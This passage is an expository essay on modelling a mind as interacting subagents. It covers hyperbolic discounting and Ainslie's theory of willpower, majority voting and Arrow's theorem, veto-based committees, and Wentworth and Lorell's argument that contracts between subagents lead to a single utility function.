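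Subagents that can read each other's decision procedures can cooperate, but they won't necessarily do so. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) points out that programs which ignore their opponent and always play an equilibrium move are still in equilibrium. If two subagents always defect, neither would therefore gain by changing alone, even if each could see how the other decides. Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem for programs, so many other outcomes are stable. Mutual transparency lets the subagents cooperate without being patient, but it doesn't determine which stable outcome they will reach.

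How far this applies to people depends on how well their parts can predict each other. The work part would need to know whether the rest part would get up from the sofa at nine, and most people's experience with such plans suggests the prediction is often poor.

### Willpower as a bargain between successive selves

Prediction is central to a theory of willpower by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, in which the players are the same person at different times. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, starts from evidence that people and animals discount delayed rewards along a hyperbolic curve:

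present value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures impatience. A constant discount factor like d takes the same proportion off a reward's value for every day of delay. A hyperbolic curve falls steeply over the first days and then flattens out.

As a result, preferences can reverse just because time passes. Let k = 1 with delays in days, and suppose someone can have 5 now or 9 tomorrow. She values the 5 at 5 and the 9 at 9/2 = 4.5, so she takes the 5. Three days earlier, she valued them at 5/4 = 1.25 and 9/5 = 1.8, and she meant to wait for the 9. Her preference switches six hours before the smaller reward arrives. Experiments have found such reversals over much longer periods. Ainslie reports that people who preferred $50 in one year to $100 in three often lost that preference when both payments were delayed another three years.

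Now suppose she faces this choice five times, three days apart, and values the whole series today.

| Day of the choice | Value today of taking 5 at once | Value today of waiting a day for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| 12 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Total | 7.85 | 8.89 |

Added together, the larger rewards are worth more than the smaller ones, even though the smaller reward is worth more in today's choice alone. Constant discounting could not produce this change, because the ratio of values would be the same for every pair of rewards and therefore for the totals. Ainslie illustrates how much the flat tail of the hyperbolic curve matters with ten rewards of 10, spaced 10 time units apart. He sets both curves so that the nearest reward is worth 1. The ten rewards are then worth 3.08 in total under hyperbolic discounting, but only 1.11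 under constant discounting.

Adding up the series does not settle the matter, however, since she can also take the 5 today and resolve to wait every other time. We can compare all four plans from today's point of view:

- take 5 today and wait every later time: 9.39
- wait every time: 8.89
- take 5 every time: 7.85
- wait today and take 5 every later time: 7.35

This is a prisoner's dilemma between today's self and the later ones. Today's self does best if it gives in while the others hold out, and worst if it holds out while the others give in. Each later self faces a similar temptation.

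Ainslie's solution is that people treat the present choice as a test case for later ones. If she gives in today, she has less reason to expect that she will hold out next time, which puts the whole series at risk. Suppose, for simplicity, that the later selves will either all wait or all give in. From today's standpoint, their waiting adds 1.54 to her payoff, and her own waiting reduces it by 0.5. She should wait only if doing so raises the probability that they will wait by at least 0.5/1.54, or about 33 percentage points.

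A thought experiment by Ainslie's collaborator John Monterosso illustrates the same point without numbers. An angel tells a smoker who is trying to quit that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now. She has no reason to refuse the cigarette she craves. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she has no reason to refuse it either. Refusing seems worth the effort only when her future smoking is in doubt.

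### Experiments on bundled choices

Ainslie's theory contains two claims that need separate tests. One is that choosing for a whole series at once makes people more patient. The other is that merely seeing a choice as a precedent has a similar effect.

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello tested both in 2001 with student volunteers. They first used an auction to find the smallest early sum of money that each student strictly preferred to a larger, later one. The students then faced this choice five times. One group chose separately each time. A second group made a single choice at the start that fixed all five. A third group chose separately, but the experimenters told them that their present choice was the best guide to their later ones. According to Ainslie, a much larger proportion of students took the later sums when one choice covered the series than when they chose separately, and the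 third group fell in between. Single and separate choices differed in the same way when the rewards were slices of pizza.

Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, tested whether eight rats would choose a larger, later reward more often when each choice determined a series of rewards. One lever delivered sugar water at once, in amounts that varied between sessions from 25 to 150 microlitres. The other always delivered 150 microlitres after three seconds. In half of the 72 sessions each press brought one reward, and in the other half it brought the chosen reward three times in a row, with the same delay each time. The rats chose the larger, later reward more often when rewards came in threes. The difference was clear in the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and smaller but significant in the second (p = 0.03). It was clearest when the immediate reward was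 between 50 and 100 microlitres, where neither lever was far more attractive than the other.

The rats are useful because nobody could have suggested to them what a sensible chooser would do. Their results support the claim that hyperbolic values add up across a series. The results are not evidence about self-prediction, because a single press fixes three rewards and leaves no later self that could break the agreement.

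The relevant evidence on self-prediction comes from the group that Kirby and Guastello told about precedents. But when these students heard that their first choice predicted the rest, they may have taken it as a hint to behave consistently and responsibly. Andre Hofmeyr and colleagues used a similar design in 2010 with smokers and non-smokers. The smokers became more patient both when they chose for the whole series at once and when they heard the suggestion about precedents, but the non-smokers did not. Ainslie thinks the non-smokers may already have been controlling their impulses, but the experiment does not establish this.

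A later laboratory study, *Do people bundle sequences of choices*, also measured risk attitudes to estimate discounting more accurately, and reported strong support for bundling when conditions allowed it. Other psychologists have found that people who see a choice as one of many similar ones may exercise less self-control, apparently because they expect to do better next time. This is the plan worth 9.39 in the example above. Whether a series strengthens or weakens resolve seems to depend on whether people see today's choice as a precedent or an exception, as Ainslie's theory predicts. But the theory can then fit either result unless experimenters independently measure how people see the choice.

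### Whether a later self can enforce the bargain

The philosopher Michael Bratman has objected that the comparison with a repeated game fails for successive selves because a later self cannot punish an earlier one. If the translator gives in to temptation tonight, tonight's self has already had its reward by the time tomorrow's self can respond. A work part that demands a whole evening, however, is still there the next day to suffer the consequences.

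Ainslie agrees that later selves have no motive to retaliate, but he argues that a loss of confidence deters defection as retaliation would. When a recovering alcoholic takes a drink, she becomes less confident that she will stay sober in the future, and without that prospect she has little reason to stay sober now. The loss harms her present self immediately, because her present self values the prospect.

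This answers the objection, but it changes the model. The threshold of 1/2 came from players who carry out threats against each other, which doesn't happen here. The new condition is that today's choice must make enough difference to what she can expect of herself. A sceptic can ask whether her choice changes her later behaviour or only reveals what it was going to be. If she would have relapsed next week anyway, refusing a drink tonight makes her feel more hopeful but no less likely to relapse. Ainslie's account is most convincing where confidence itself affects later choices, so that one lapse makes the next more likely.

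But an earlier self can restrict a later one. Adrian Piper discusses an example in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, while explaining Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, which says that a rational person can simply carry out a plan she had good reason to adopt. Irene wants to diet but expects to give up, so she considers having her dentist wire her jaw shut. Her earlier self values sticking to the diet at 5, the wired jaw at 4 and abandoning the diet at 1. Her later self values them at 3, 1 and 5. Both selves would rather stick to the diet than have the jaw wired, which gives them a basis for agreement.

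The agreement can still fail, because if the earlier self trusts the later one and skips the dentist, the later self can abandon the diet and get 5 instead of 3. Piper suggests that gratitude and relief at having escaped the wire may keep Irene to her plan. Another possible answer comes from the programs that read each other. If the earlier self can tell whether the later one is disposed to keep the diet, a later self with that disposition escapes the wire and gets 3, while one without it gets 1. This works only if Irene can predict her own behaviour well and the disposition lasts even when she would gain by breaking the plan.

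Even when successive selves can reach an agreement, they have many to choose from. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve would not threaten the rest of the year. She can say the same about her birthday, and then about Saturdays. Ainslie thinks people keep rules more easily when there is a bright line between observing and breaking them, as there is between some drinking and none. A dieter has to eat something, so any limit looks negotiable. He cites figures that about half of alcoholics eventually stop drinking, while 5 per cent of overweight dieters achieve lasting weight loss. The contrast fits his theory, although the body's resistance to losing weight could explain much of it.

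Ainslie accepts that his theory therefore cannot predict a unique choice from a person's prior incentives. The preferences of his selves, like those of the parts in the folk theorem, do not determine which outcome they settle on. He also thinks that people can adopt a personal rule of discounting at a constant rate, at least for money, and may follow it until it feels natural. If so, the consistent preferences over time that economists often assume may result from a truce between selves, and would last only as long as the truce held.

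### Hot and cold selves with a shared budget

Another way to fix the outcome is to put something in charge of the parts' resources. *Allocation among multiple selves* (Liu, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2025) models a person as an executive called Ego and two selves, Hot and Cold. Ego divides a budget between Hot and Cold, and each spends its share on a temptation good and an ordinary good. Because the selves share a body, both benefit from whatever either one buys. Both like both goods, but Hot cares relatively more about the temptation good. Ego cares only about how satisfied Hot and Cold are.

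In the worked example, Hot would ideally spend 70 per cent of the whole budget on the temptation, chocolate, and Cold would spend 40 per cent. If Cold controls less than 30 per cent of the money, Hot can buy enough of both goods to bring about its own ideal. If Cold controls more than 60 per cent, Cold can do the same. Between these limits, each self spends its entire share on the good it cares about more, because it knows its counterpart is already buying too much of the other good. Cold therefore buys no chocolate, though it would buy some if it were alone.

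Ego always chooses a division between Hot's ideal and Cold's ideal. At Hot's ideal, shifting a little money towards Cold leaves Hot almost as well off and makes Cold clearly better off. The reverse is true at Cold's ideal. If Ego gives the two selves equal weight, the best division in the example gives Cold about 46 per cent. The person then spends the other 54 per cent on the temptation, and neither self gets the mixture it wanted.

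The selves behave like extremists, but unlike in mutual defection, any other way of spending the budget would make at least one of them worse off. The person is therefore self-aligned on the Pareto reading. Ego's division also leads to the same total purchases Ego would have chosen if it had bought everything itself, so an observer would find her purchases consistent with a single utility function. This consistency depends on Ego giving the selves stable weights. Liu and colleagues mention a study of food purchases in which the healthy share fell from January to December each year, and whose model lets the weights change over time. If the weights do shift this way, no fixed ranking of shopping baskets will describe the shopper all year.

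The model assumes that Hot and Cold are separate selves with lasting preferences. Ainslie had already given reasons to doubt this assumption when discussing earlier planner-and-doer models. He pointed out that the same motive can play both roles. Someone plotting revenge on a rival may be giving in to a temptation that harms her long-term friendships, yet to carry out the plot she has to restrain her urge to strike too early. He also cited brain-imaging studies from 2007 and 2010 in which all the regions that value rewards responded to delayed ones and discounted them at the same rate. These findings count against a hot self and a cold self in separate parts of the brain. Liu and colleagues' model does not depend on that anatomical claim, but it does require an Ego that can allocate money, time or attention between the two sides and cannot simply choose for them.

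## Subagents that vote or hold vetoes

Ego kept a shopper's purchases consistent by dividing a budget between her two selves. A mind without anything like Ego might settle its conflicts by voting. Majority voting counts how many subagents prefer one option to another, so no one has to compare how strongly they feel.

Two parts that disagree will always tie, so suppose the translator has a third part, which wants her to see friends. The three parts rank her possible evenings like this:

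| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work part | work | rest | friends |
| Rest part | rest | friends | work |
| Social part | friends | work | rest |

Work beats rest by two votes to one, because the work part and the social part both prefer it. Rest beats friends with the votes of the work part and the rest part, and friends beat work with the votes of the rest part and the social part. The majority's preferences therefore form a Condorcet cycle, even though each part's ranking is transitive and none of the parts is confused. Holton imagined the same cycle in a person's decisions about her own desires.

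Three parts can strictly rank three options in 6³ = 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle under majority voting.

### A money pump against the majority

A money pump turns the cycle into a loss. Suppose each part values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0, and loses 0.1 for every dollar the translator spends. She plans to work tonight. An acquaintance offers to swap her evening of work for an evening with friends, then that for an evening of rest, and then that for an evening of work, charging $1 for each swap.

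| | Work part | Rest part | Social part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start: work, nothing paid | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| After the first trade: friends, $1 paid | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| After the second trade: rest, $2 paid | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 |
| After the third trade: work, $3 paid | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

Two of the three parts gain from each trade, so every trade passes. The translator ends up with the evening she started with and $3 less, and all three parts would rather be back at the start, so she is not self-aligned on the Pareto reading. She also fails the more moderate test, because every trade overrode one of her parts.

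The pump relies on the parts voting on each trade as if no other would follow. Suppose instead they know that these three trades are coming and that refusing one ends the series. They can then see that trading friends for rest would lead to work and a total loss of $3. The rest part and the social part both prefer staying with friends to that outcome, so they vote against the second trade. The translator pays $1 and sees her friends. Foresight limits the loss here, but the order of the offers still decides how she spends the evening.

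### May's experiment on marriage partners

The mathematician Kenneth May thought that one person could go round in a circle like this when judging options by several criteria. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, tested the idea on 62 college students. He described three hypothetical marriage partners, x, y and z, who differed in three qualities:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
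|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
| Beauty | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

The students chose between two partners at a time, on separate occasions, and could not declare a tie. Partner x is better than y on two of the three qualities, y is better than z on two, and z is better than x on two. Seventeen students, or 27 per cent, chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. May explained their choices as majority voting among the three qualities.

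All 17 circles ran the same way, which is good evidence that something like a count of qualities produced them. Students who tossed a coin for each pair would have gone in a circle about as often, since two of the eight possible patterns of choice are circular, but about half of their circles would have run the other way. The other 45 students must have done something else, because counting qualities would have led them into the circle too. They may have cared more about one quality than the others.

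May's data cannot distinguish a settled circular preference from wavering, because that requires repeated choices. Wang, He and He, in *Transitive mate preferences*, collected repeated choices between pairs of potential romantic partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. They compared four models that require transitive preferences with four that allow cycles, and all the transitive models fitted the choices better overall. This makes it unlikely that people regularly have circular preferences when choosing a partner. It is weaker evidence against subagents that vote, because majority voting produces no cycle for most combinations of their rankings.

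### How many selves a model needs

Majority voting can also represent almost any behaviour if we are free to invent the voters. McGarvey (1953) showed in *A Theorem on the Construction of Voting Paradoxes* that it can produce any pattern of preferences between pairs of options. To make the majority prefer x to y, we can add two voters. One ranks x first, y second and the remaining options after them. The other ranks the remaining options in the reverse order, followed by x and then y. Both prefer x to y, and they cancel each other out on every other pair. Ten options form 45 pairs, so 90 voters chosen in this way, two for each pair, can produce any of the 2⁴⁵ possible patterns.

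Selves that take turns in charge can do the same with far smaller numbers. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) considered someone who picks one option from every possible menu drawn from N options. They asked how many rankings it takes to explain her choices, if each choice only has to rank first on its menu in one of them. One of their examples is a diner who orders chicken from a menu of steak and chicken, but steak if the menu also has frog's legs. Two rankings explain his choices, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without.

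No pattern of choices needs more than N − 1 rankings to explain it. Let b be an option the person does not choose from the full menu, and for each of the other N − 1 options, let one ranking put that option first and b second. If she chooses something other than b, the ranking that puts her choice first explains it. If she chooses b, some other option must be missing from the menu, since she does not choose b from the full menu. The ranking that puts the missing option first explains this choice, because b is the best of what remains.

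With three options, two rankings are therefore always enough. Suppose the translator's choices between pairs follow the Condorcet cycle, and she works when all three evenings are available. Two selves can account for all these choices, one ranking work over rest over friends and the other ranking friends over rest over work. Kalai and colleagues also proved that, as N grows, the proportion of choice patterns that need fewer than N − 1 rankings tends to zero. An explanation of someone's choices among 20 options tells us something about her if it uses only two selves, but nothing if it uses 19, because 19 selves could have explained any choices.

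The smallest number of rankings that can explain someone's choices may be a poor guide to how they choose. If a guest always takes the second-largest slice of cake, explaining his choices among N slices requires log₂N rankings, rounded up, so four for 16 slices. A single ranking combined with politeness is a better explanation. Someone who always picks the middle option requires even more rankings. If there are 100 options in a line and she chooses from menus with an odd number of them, she requires more than 40 rankings and perhaps as many as 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest that she may have two opposed motives and try to balance them in every choice, which can look like dozens of selves taking turns.

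This suggests that we should specify how the selves combine before we count them. We also need to limit their number, because Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, found that even a fully specified theory of how selves combine typically has no testable implications without such a limit. They measured how irregular a person's choices are by counting violations of the rule that an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen when other options drop out. The number of violations a model is sure to accommodate rises linearly with the number of selves. Someone who explains the translator by her parts therefore needs independent evidence of how many she has.

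### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could do better than majority voting. He set out the properties that such a rule should have, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* lists. Applied to the parts of a mind, they are:

- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking of the options, never a cycle.
- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule can handle any rankings the parts may have.
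- *Weak Pareto*: if every part prefers x to y, so does the whole.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no part is such that the whole always agrees with its strict preferences.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the whole compares x and y depends only on how the parts compare x and y.

Arrow proved that no rule has all five properties when there are at least three options and a finite number of parts. His independence condition limits which rankings the rule may use, and is different from the independence axiom for lotteries.

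The theorem doesn't rule out a mind in which the work part decides everything, which violates non-dictatorship, or one that follows a fixed timetable whatever its parts want, which violates weak Pareto.

We can keep majority voting if we give up unrestricted domain. Suppose the options lie on a line, such as the number of hours the translator works tonight, and each part likes options less the further they lie from its favourite in either direction. Such rankings are called single-peaked, and the economist Duncan Black showed that an odd number of parts with single-peaked rankings never produces a majority cycle. Condorcet's example therefore cannot be single-peaked, as Morreau (2025) observes in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*. Whichever of work, rest and friends we place in the middle of the line, one of the translator's three parts ranks it last, and a single-peaked ranking never puts the middle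 of three options last. Majority voting may therefore serve a mind well when its parts disagree about how much of something to do, and fail when they want different kinds of things.

Scoring rules satisfy the other conditions but violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the Borda count, each part gives two points to its first choice out of three, one to its second and none to its last. Suppose three parts of a mind rank work over rest over dithering, and two rank rest over dithering over work. Rest wins with 7 points to 6 for work. If the two parts instead rank rest over work over dithering, work wins with 8 points to 7. The mind as a whole now prefers work to rest, although no part has changed how it ranks those two. The two parts that want rest therefore have a reason to exaggerate how much they dislike work. Rules that add up the parts' utilities also violate independence, since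 they use information about strength of preference that rankings leave out.

The remaining way around Arrow's theorem is to weaken social ordering, which leads towards vetoes. Gibbard (2014), in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma*, examined rules that keep Arrow's other conditions but allow intransitive indifference, so the whole can be indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, while preferring x to z. He proved that every such rule is what he calls a "liberum veto oligarchy", in which a fixed group of parts gets its way whenever it is unanimous, and the whole is indifferent whenever the group disagrees. The name comes from the old Polish parliament, where a single member could block a decision.

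An even weaker requirement is that strict preferences never form a cycle. Blair and Pollak (1982) showed that if there are more options than individuals, some individual must still be able to veto at least a certain number of pairwise comparisons. As the number of options grows without limit, the share of pairs that this individual can veto approaches 100 per cent. A mind has few parts compared with the number of things it could do, so if it avoids cycles and meets Arrow's other conditions, at least one part must have a veto over nearly every pair of options.

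### Unanimity in the prisoner's dilemma

If an oligarchy must treat all the parts alike, every part belongs to it and has a veto. The whole then prefers one option to another only if no part objects and at least one is in favour. In the translator's prisoner's dilemma, the work part and the rest part get (3, 3) from splitting the evening, (5, 0) from working, (0, 5) from resting and (1, 1) from dithering. The whole can rank only one of the six pairs of outcomes. It prefers splitting the evening (mutual cooperation) to dithering (mutual defection), because both parts do. In each of the other five pairs, the option that is better for one part is worse for the other.

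Gibbard's rule counts such disagreements as indifference. The translator would then be indifferent between working and splitting the evening, and between working and dithering, although she prefers splitting to dithering. If we require indifference to be transitive, we have to treat the five pairs as unranked instead. If resting improved a little for both parts, from (0, 5) to (0.1, 5.1), someone indifferent between splitting the evening and resting would switch to resting, but the translator's work part would still veto the move.

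Because so many pairs are unranked, the outcome depends heavily on what the translator is doing when the evening begins, and the veto protects whichever part is ahead at that point. If she is dithering, both parts agree to divide the evening, but if she is already working, the work part blocks every change and she works until bedtime.

### Representing preferences by a committee

John Wentworth's 2019 essay *Why Subagents?* focuses on this attachment to the present situation. When an agent ranks neither of two options above the other, Wentworth takes it to prefer whichever one it already has. His main example is someone choosing among plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, and pepperoni-and-mushroom pizzas. This person prefers any topping to plain cheese, and both toppings to one, but will not trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni.

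A committee of two can represent this person. One member cares only about having pepperoni, the other only about having mushrooms, and each vetoes any trade that would lower its own utility.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee starts with a plain cheese pizza and accepts either topping, since one member gains and the other loses nothing. It then accepts an upgrade to both toppings. The pepperoni member vetoes trading a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, and the mushroom member vetoes the reverse trade.

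We could also try to describe the person with a single set of numbers, such as 0 for plain cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushroom and 3 for both. Wentworth calls this a weak utility function. A pizza she prefers always has the higher number, but a higher number does not always mean she prefers it. Swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom would work equally well. With a weak utility function, we therefore treat her attitude to the two toppings as a ranking we have not yet discovered, whereas with the committee we treat it as a settled refusal to trade.

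Wentworth claims that a committee of this kind can represent any acyclic preferences over finitely many states. To build one, we draw an arrow from each state to every state the agent prefers to it, and we count one state as preferred to another if a chain of arrows leads to it from the other. Because there are no cycles, we can sort the states into a full ranking in which every arrow points upwards. If two states A and B are unranked, no chain connects them, so adding an arrow in either direction creates no cycle, and we can find one full ranking with A above B and another with B above A. If we do this for every unranked pair and make each full ranking a committee member, the members will agree on all the agent's preferences and disagree about every pair she leaves unranked.

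This method usually produces more members than necessary. The smallest number that works is called the order dimension of the preferences. For the four pizzas it is 2, since a single member would have to rank pepperoni against mushroom. If the person also liked olives and treated them the same way, there would be eight possible pizzas and the order dimension would be 3. With infinitely many states, the committee may need infinitely many members.

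Knowing how many members there are does not tell us how each one ranks the options. The translator's choices under unanimity fit her actual parts. From best to worst, her work part ranks her evenings as work, split, dither, rest, and her rest part ranks them as rest, split, dither, work. Her choices fit equally well with a second pair, in which one member ranks them as split, dither, work, rest and the other as rest, work, split, dither, because the members of each pair agree only that splitting beats dithering. An observer who inferred the second pair from her behaviour would wrongly conclude that one of her parts ranks dithering above both work and rest.

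Wentworth hypothesises that human behaviour approximates the choices of a committee of utility maximisers. One commenter on the essay doubted that human minds require unanimity, because people who struggle with self-control seem to have groups of parts fighting over what to do. Another replied that we need only count the parts strong enough to block a particular decision, and that the decision will look unanimous among those. This reply makes the hypothesis more plausible, but also harder to test unless we can say in advance which parts are strong enough. Wentworth also held that a committee with vetoes does not throw away resources, which *Why Not Subagents?* later disputed.

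### Path dependence and hidden state

Vetoes make the translator's evening depend on where she started, but preferences can also depend on how someone reached her present position. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. No single ranking of the cities fits both preferences. The conflict disappears if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as different states, and do the same for Boston. The traveller can't go directly from one New York state to the other, so she has no preference between them, and her ranking of the new states is incomplete.

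The traveller's route is an example of hidden state, an internal variable that changes with a system's choices and that outsiders may not see. In a financial market, the hidden state is the distribution of wealth among the traders. Suppose a market has two traders, who start with $100 each and trade with outsiders. One always keeps half her money in shares, and the other keeps all of his in cash. If the share price doubles, the first trader has $150 and adjusts her holding to $75 in shares. If the price then falls back to its starting level, those shares are worth $37.50 and she has $112.50 in total. She adjusts again, to $56.25 in shares.

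The market now has $212.50, including $56.25 in shares. If the price had never moved and the cash trader had inherited $12.50, the market would have had the same total wealth at the same price, but only $50 in shares. The market's holdings therefore depend on which trader has the money, so no utility function over prices and total wealth can predict them. The market also has no preference between the two distributions of wealth, because neither trader would agree to give the other money.

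A mind could have hidden state of the same kind if its parts gained or lost influence over time. In Ainslie's account of willpower, each lapse changes a person's confidence in her later selves, so two people with different records of lapses may act differently when they face the same temptation.

But if we split states finely enough, no behaviour contains a cycle, just as some ranking of whole histories always fitted the translator's past evenings. Even the majority that paid $3 to return to an evening of work passed through four different states, and we recognised a money pump only because all three parts preferred the first state to the last. Someone who explains choices by a hidden state therefore has to identify that state from something other than those choices, just as someone who uses a multi-self model needs independent evidence about the number of selves.

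### Vetoes over lotteries

Wentworth's argument covers choices under certainty, and he left uncertainty as an open conjecture. Mathematicians and economists had already worked out much of the answer for lotteries with known probabilities. Robert Aumann argued in 1962 that completeness is perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, even as a standard for rational agents. In his example, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea. She prefers the gamble if the chances are reversed, but she is unwilling to name the exact probability at which her preference changes.

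Aumann showed that if we drop completeness and keep the rest of the theory, a utility function still exists. If the agent prefers A to B, then A has the higher expected utility. But as with Wentworth's numbers for pizzas, A can have the higher number without the agent preferring it to B.

A set of utility functions can represent the preferences exactly. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, states the result, which he credits to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells in 1998 and to Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok in 2004. Suppose there are finitely many possible outcomes. An agent who counts every lottery as at least as good as itself satisfies transitivity, independence and a version of continuity if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

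A ≽ B exactly when EUᵤ(A) ≥ EUᵤ(B) for every u in U,

where EUᵤ is expected utility calculated with the function u. If U contains a single function, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem again. If it contains several, each acts as a committee member with a veto. With infinitely many outcomes, the axioms no longer guarantee that such a set exists.

With a single utility function, the translator was indifferent between a certain evening of rest and a gamble on finishing her chapter when the chance of finishing was exactly 3/4. Suppose instead that two of her parts both rank finishing above rest and rest above dithering. Both assign a utility of 1 to finishing and 0 to dithering, but one assigns 0.6 to rest and the other 0.9. She prefers the gamble if the chance of finishing is at least 0.9, and rest if it is at most 0.6. Between those values she has no preference, and a slightly higher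 chance of finishing usually doesn't give her one.

Gambles can also help parts with vetoes agree. In the prisoner's dilemma, the parts don't both prefer working to dithering, or resting to dithering. But if the translator tosses a coin to decide between working and resting, each part has an expected utility of 2.5, so both prefer the coin toss to dithering. They would accept any gamble between the two in which the probability of working is between 1/5 and 4/5. So a mind that could not split its evenings could still avoid dithering by choosing at random.

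Like the pizza committee, the set U doesn't identify a mind's real parts. If two utility functions both rank A above B, so does every weighted average of them, so adding those averages to the committee changes none of its decisions. A mind with two parts can therefore have exactly the same preferences over lotteries as a mind with infinitely many.

The theorem also doesn't determine what the agent does when it has no ranking between two options. Danan describes completeness as the property that lets preferences guide every possible decision, and a committee with vetoes lacks it. Wentworth's answer is that the agent keeps what it has, but this works only if it already has one of the options. When the translator comes home, she is neither at her desk nor on the sofa, so her two parts have no current state to protect with their vetoes. Her choice may then depend on habit, or on whether the desk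 or the sofa is nearer the door.

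## Whether subagents with vetoes should agree on one utility function

Wentworth argued in 2019 that a committee whose members all hold vetoes need not waste anything, even if no utility function describes its choices. He withdrew the claim in 2023. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the members can all expect to do better by signing a contract that limits their vetoes. Once they have made every worthwhile contract of this kind, the committee behaves as if it had one utility function. Wentworth credits the idea to AI alignment researcher Nate Soares.

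### A contract about pizza

Wentworth and Lorell use themselves as the example. John and David must share a pizza, and their utilities are:

| | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

They start with cheese and get three chances to swap their pizza for another chosen at random. They swap only if both prefer the new pizza. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy because it would lower his utility from 2 to 1, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni because it would lower his from 3 to 2. But both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

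Suppose each gives up his veto over one swap. John allows mushroom to be swapped for anchovy, so he loses 1 and David gains 2. David allows anchovy to be swapped for pepperoni, so he loses 1 and John gains 2. If the two swaps happen equally often, both gain overall. The pair now has a complete ranking, with sausage first, then pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese.

But the swaps may not happen equally often. Suppose two fifths of the offers are for pepperoni, and one fifth each for mushroom, anchovy and sausage. The table shows how likely the men are to end up with each pizza, and what each man can expect.

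| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage | David's expected utility | John's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 3.2% | 35.2% | 12.8% | 48.8% | 3.072 | 3.200 |
| Both give up a veto | 0.8% | 44.8% | 5.6% | 48.8% | 3.024 | 3.368 |
| Randomised contract | 0.8% | 37.6% | 12.8% | 48.8% | 3.096 | 3.224 |

If both simply give up a veto, David loses, because he gives up anchovy more often than he gains it. (If all four toppings were equally likely, both men would gain.) Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John gives up his veto for certain, and a random draw when they sign decides whether David gives up his. If David's chance of losing his veto is 5/14, anchovy is exactly as likely as without a contract. The only change is that 2.4 per cent of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both men prefer.

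Each man gains 0.024 on a scale from 0 to 4, so even a little trouble in drawing up the contract would cancel the benefit. The contract will also sometimes require John to accept anchovy in place of mushroom, which he prefers. A mind that signed such a contract would no longer be self-aligned in the moderate sense, which forbids overriding any part, even though every part would expect to be better off.

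### From one contract to a utility function

The contract works because the pair's preferences are what Wentworth and Lorell call strongly incomplete. A system has such preferences when it prefers one state to another but has no preference between a third state and either of them. Here, the pair prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either one. The translator's preferences are also strongly incomplete when each of her parts holds a veto, since she prefers splitting the evening to dithering but has no preference between either of those and working.

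If a system prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them, no utility function can represent its preferences, because C would need the same utility as both A and B.

Wentworth and Lorell's general claim is that a system with strongly incomplete preferences over finitely many states can always improve on them by a randomised contract. The contract adds a preference for C over A with one probability and a preference for B over C with another. Raising the first probability makes C more frequent, and raising the second makes it less frequent. Set both to 1 and see how often C now occurs:

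- If C is more frequent than before the contract, keep the preference for B over C certain and lower the other probability. At 0, C would be less frequent than it was originally, so some value in between restores its original frequency.
- If C is less frequent than before, keep the preference for C over A certain and lower the other probability until C is back at its original frequency. This is how David's 5/14 arises.

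In both cases the frequency of C stays the same while some probability moves from A to B. Having B instead of A may also affect which later swaps the system accepts. Wentworth and Lorell expect these further effects to be good on balance if the subagents value each state partly for what they can later exchange it for, but do not prove this.

The other half of the argument is that preferences without strong incompleteness can be represented by a utility function. We can put two states in the same group if the system has no preference between them. Suppose the system prefers x to y, and let x′ be any other state in x's group. If the system had no preference between x′ and y, then x′ would be unranked against both x and y, which is strong incompleteness. If it preferred y to x′, then by transitivity it would prefer x to x′, but those two are in the same group. It therefore prefers x′ to y. The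 same reasoning applies to the other members of y's group, so the system prefers every state in x's group to every state in y's. We can number the groups from worst to best and use the numbers as utilities.

On this argument, strongly incomplete preferences are unstable because the subagents can always gain by making another contract. They stop making contracts only when a utility function describes the mind as a whole.

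This utility function is much weaker than von Neumann and Morgenstern's. It ranks states but not gambles, so the argument does not establish the independence axiom. When a reader asked about that axiom in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth replied that he had not looked into it much.

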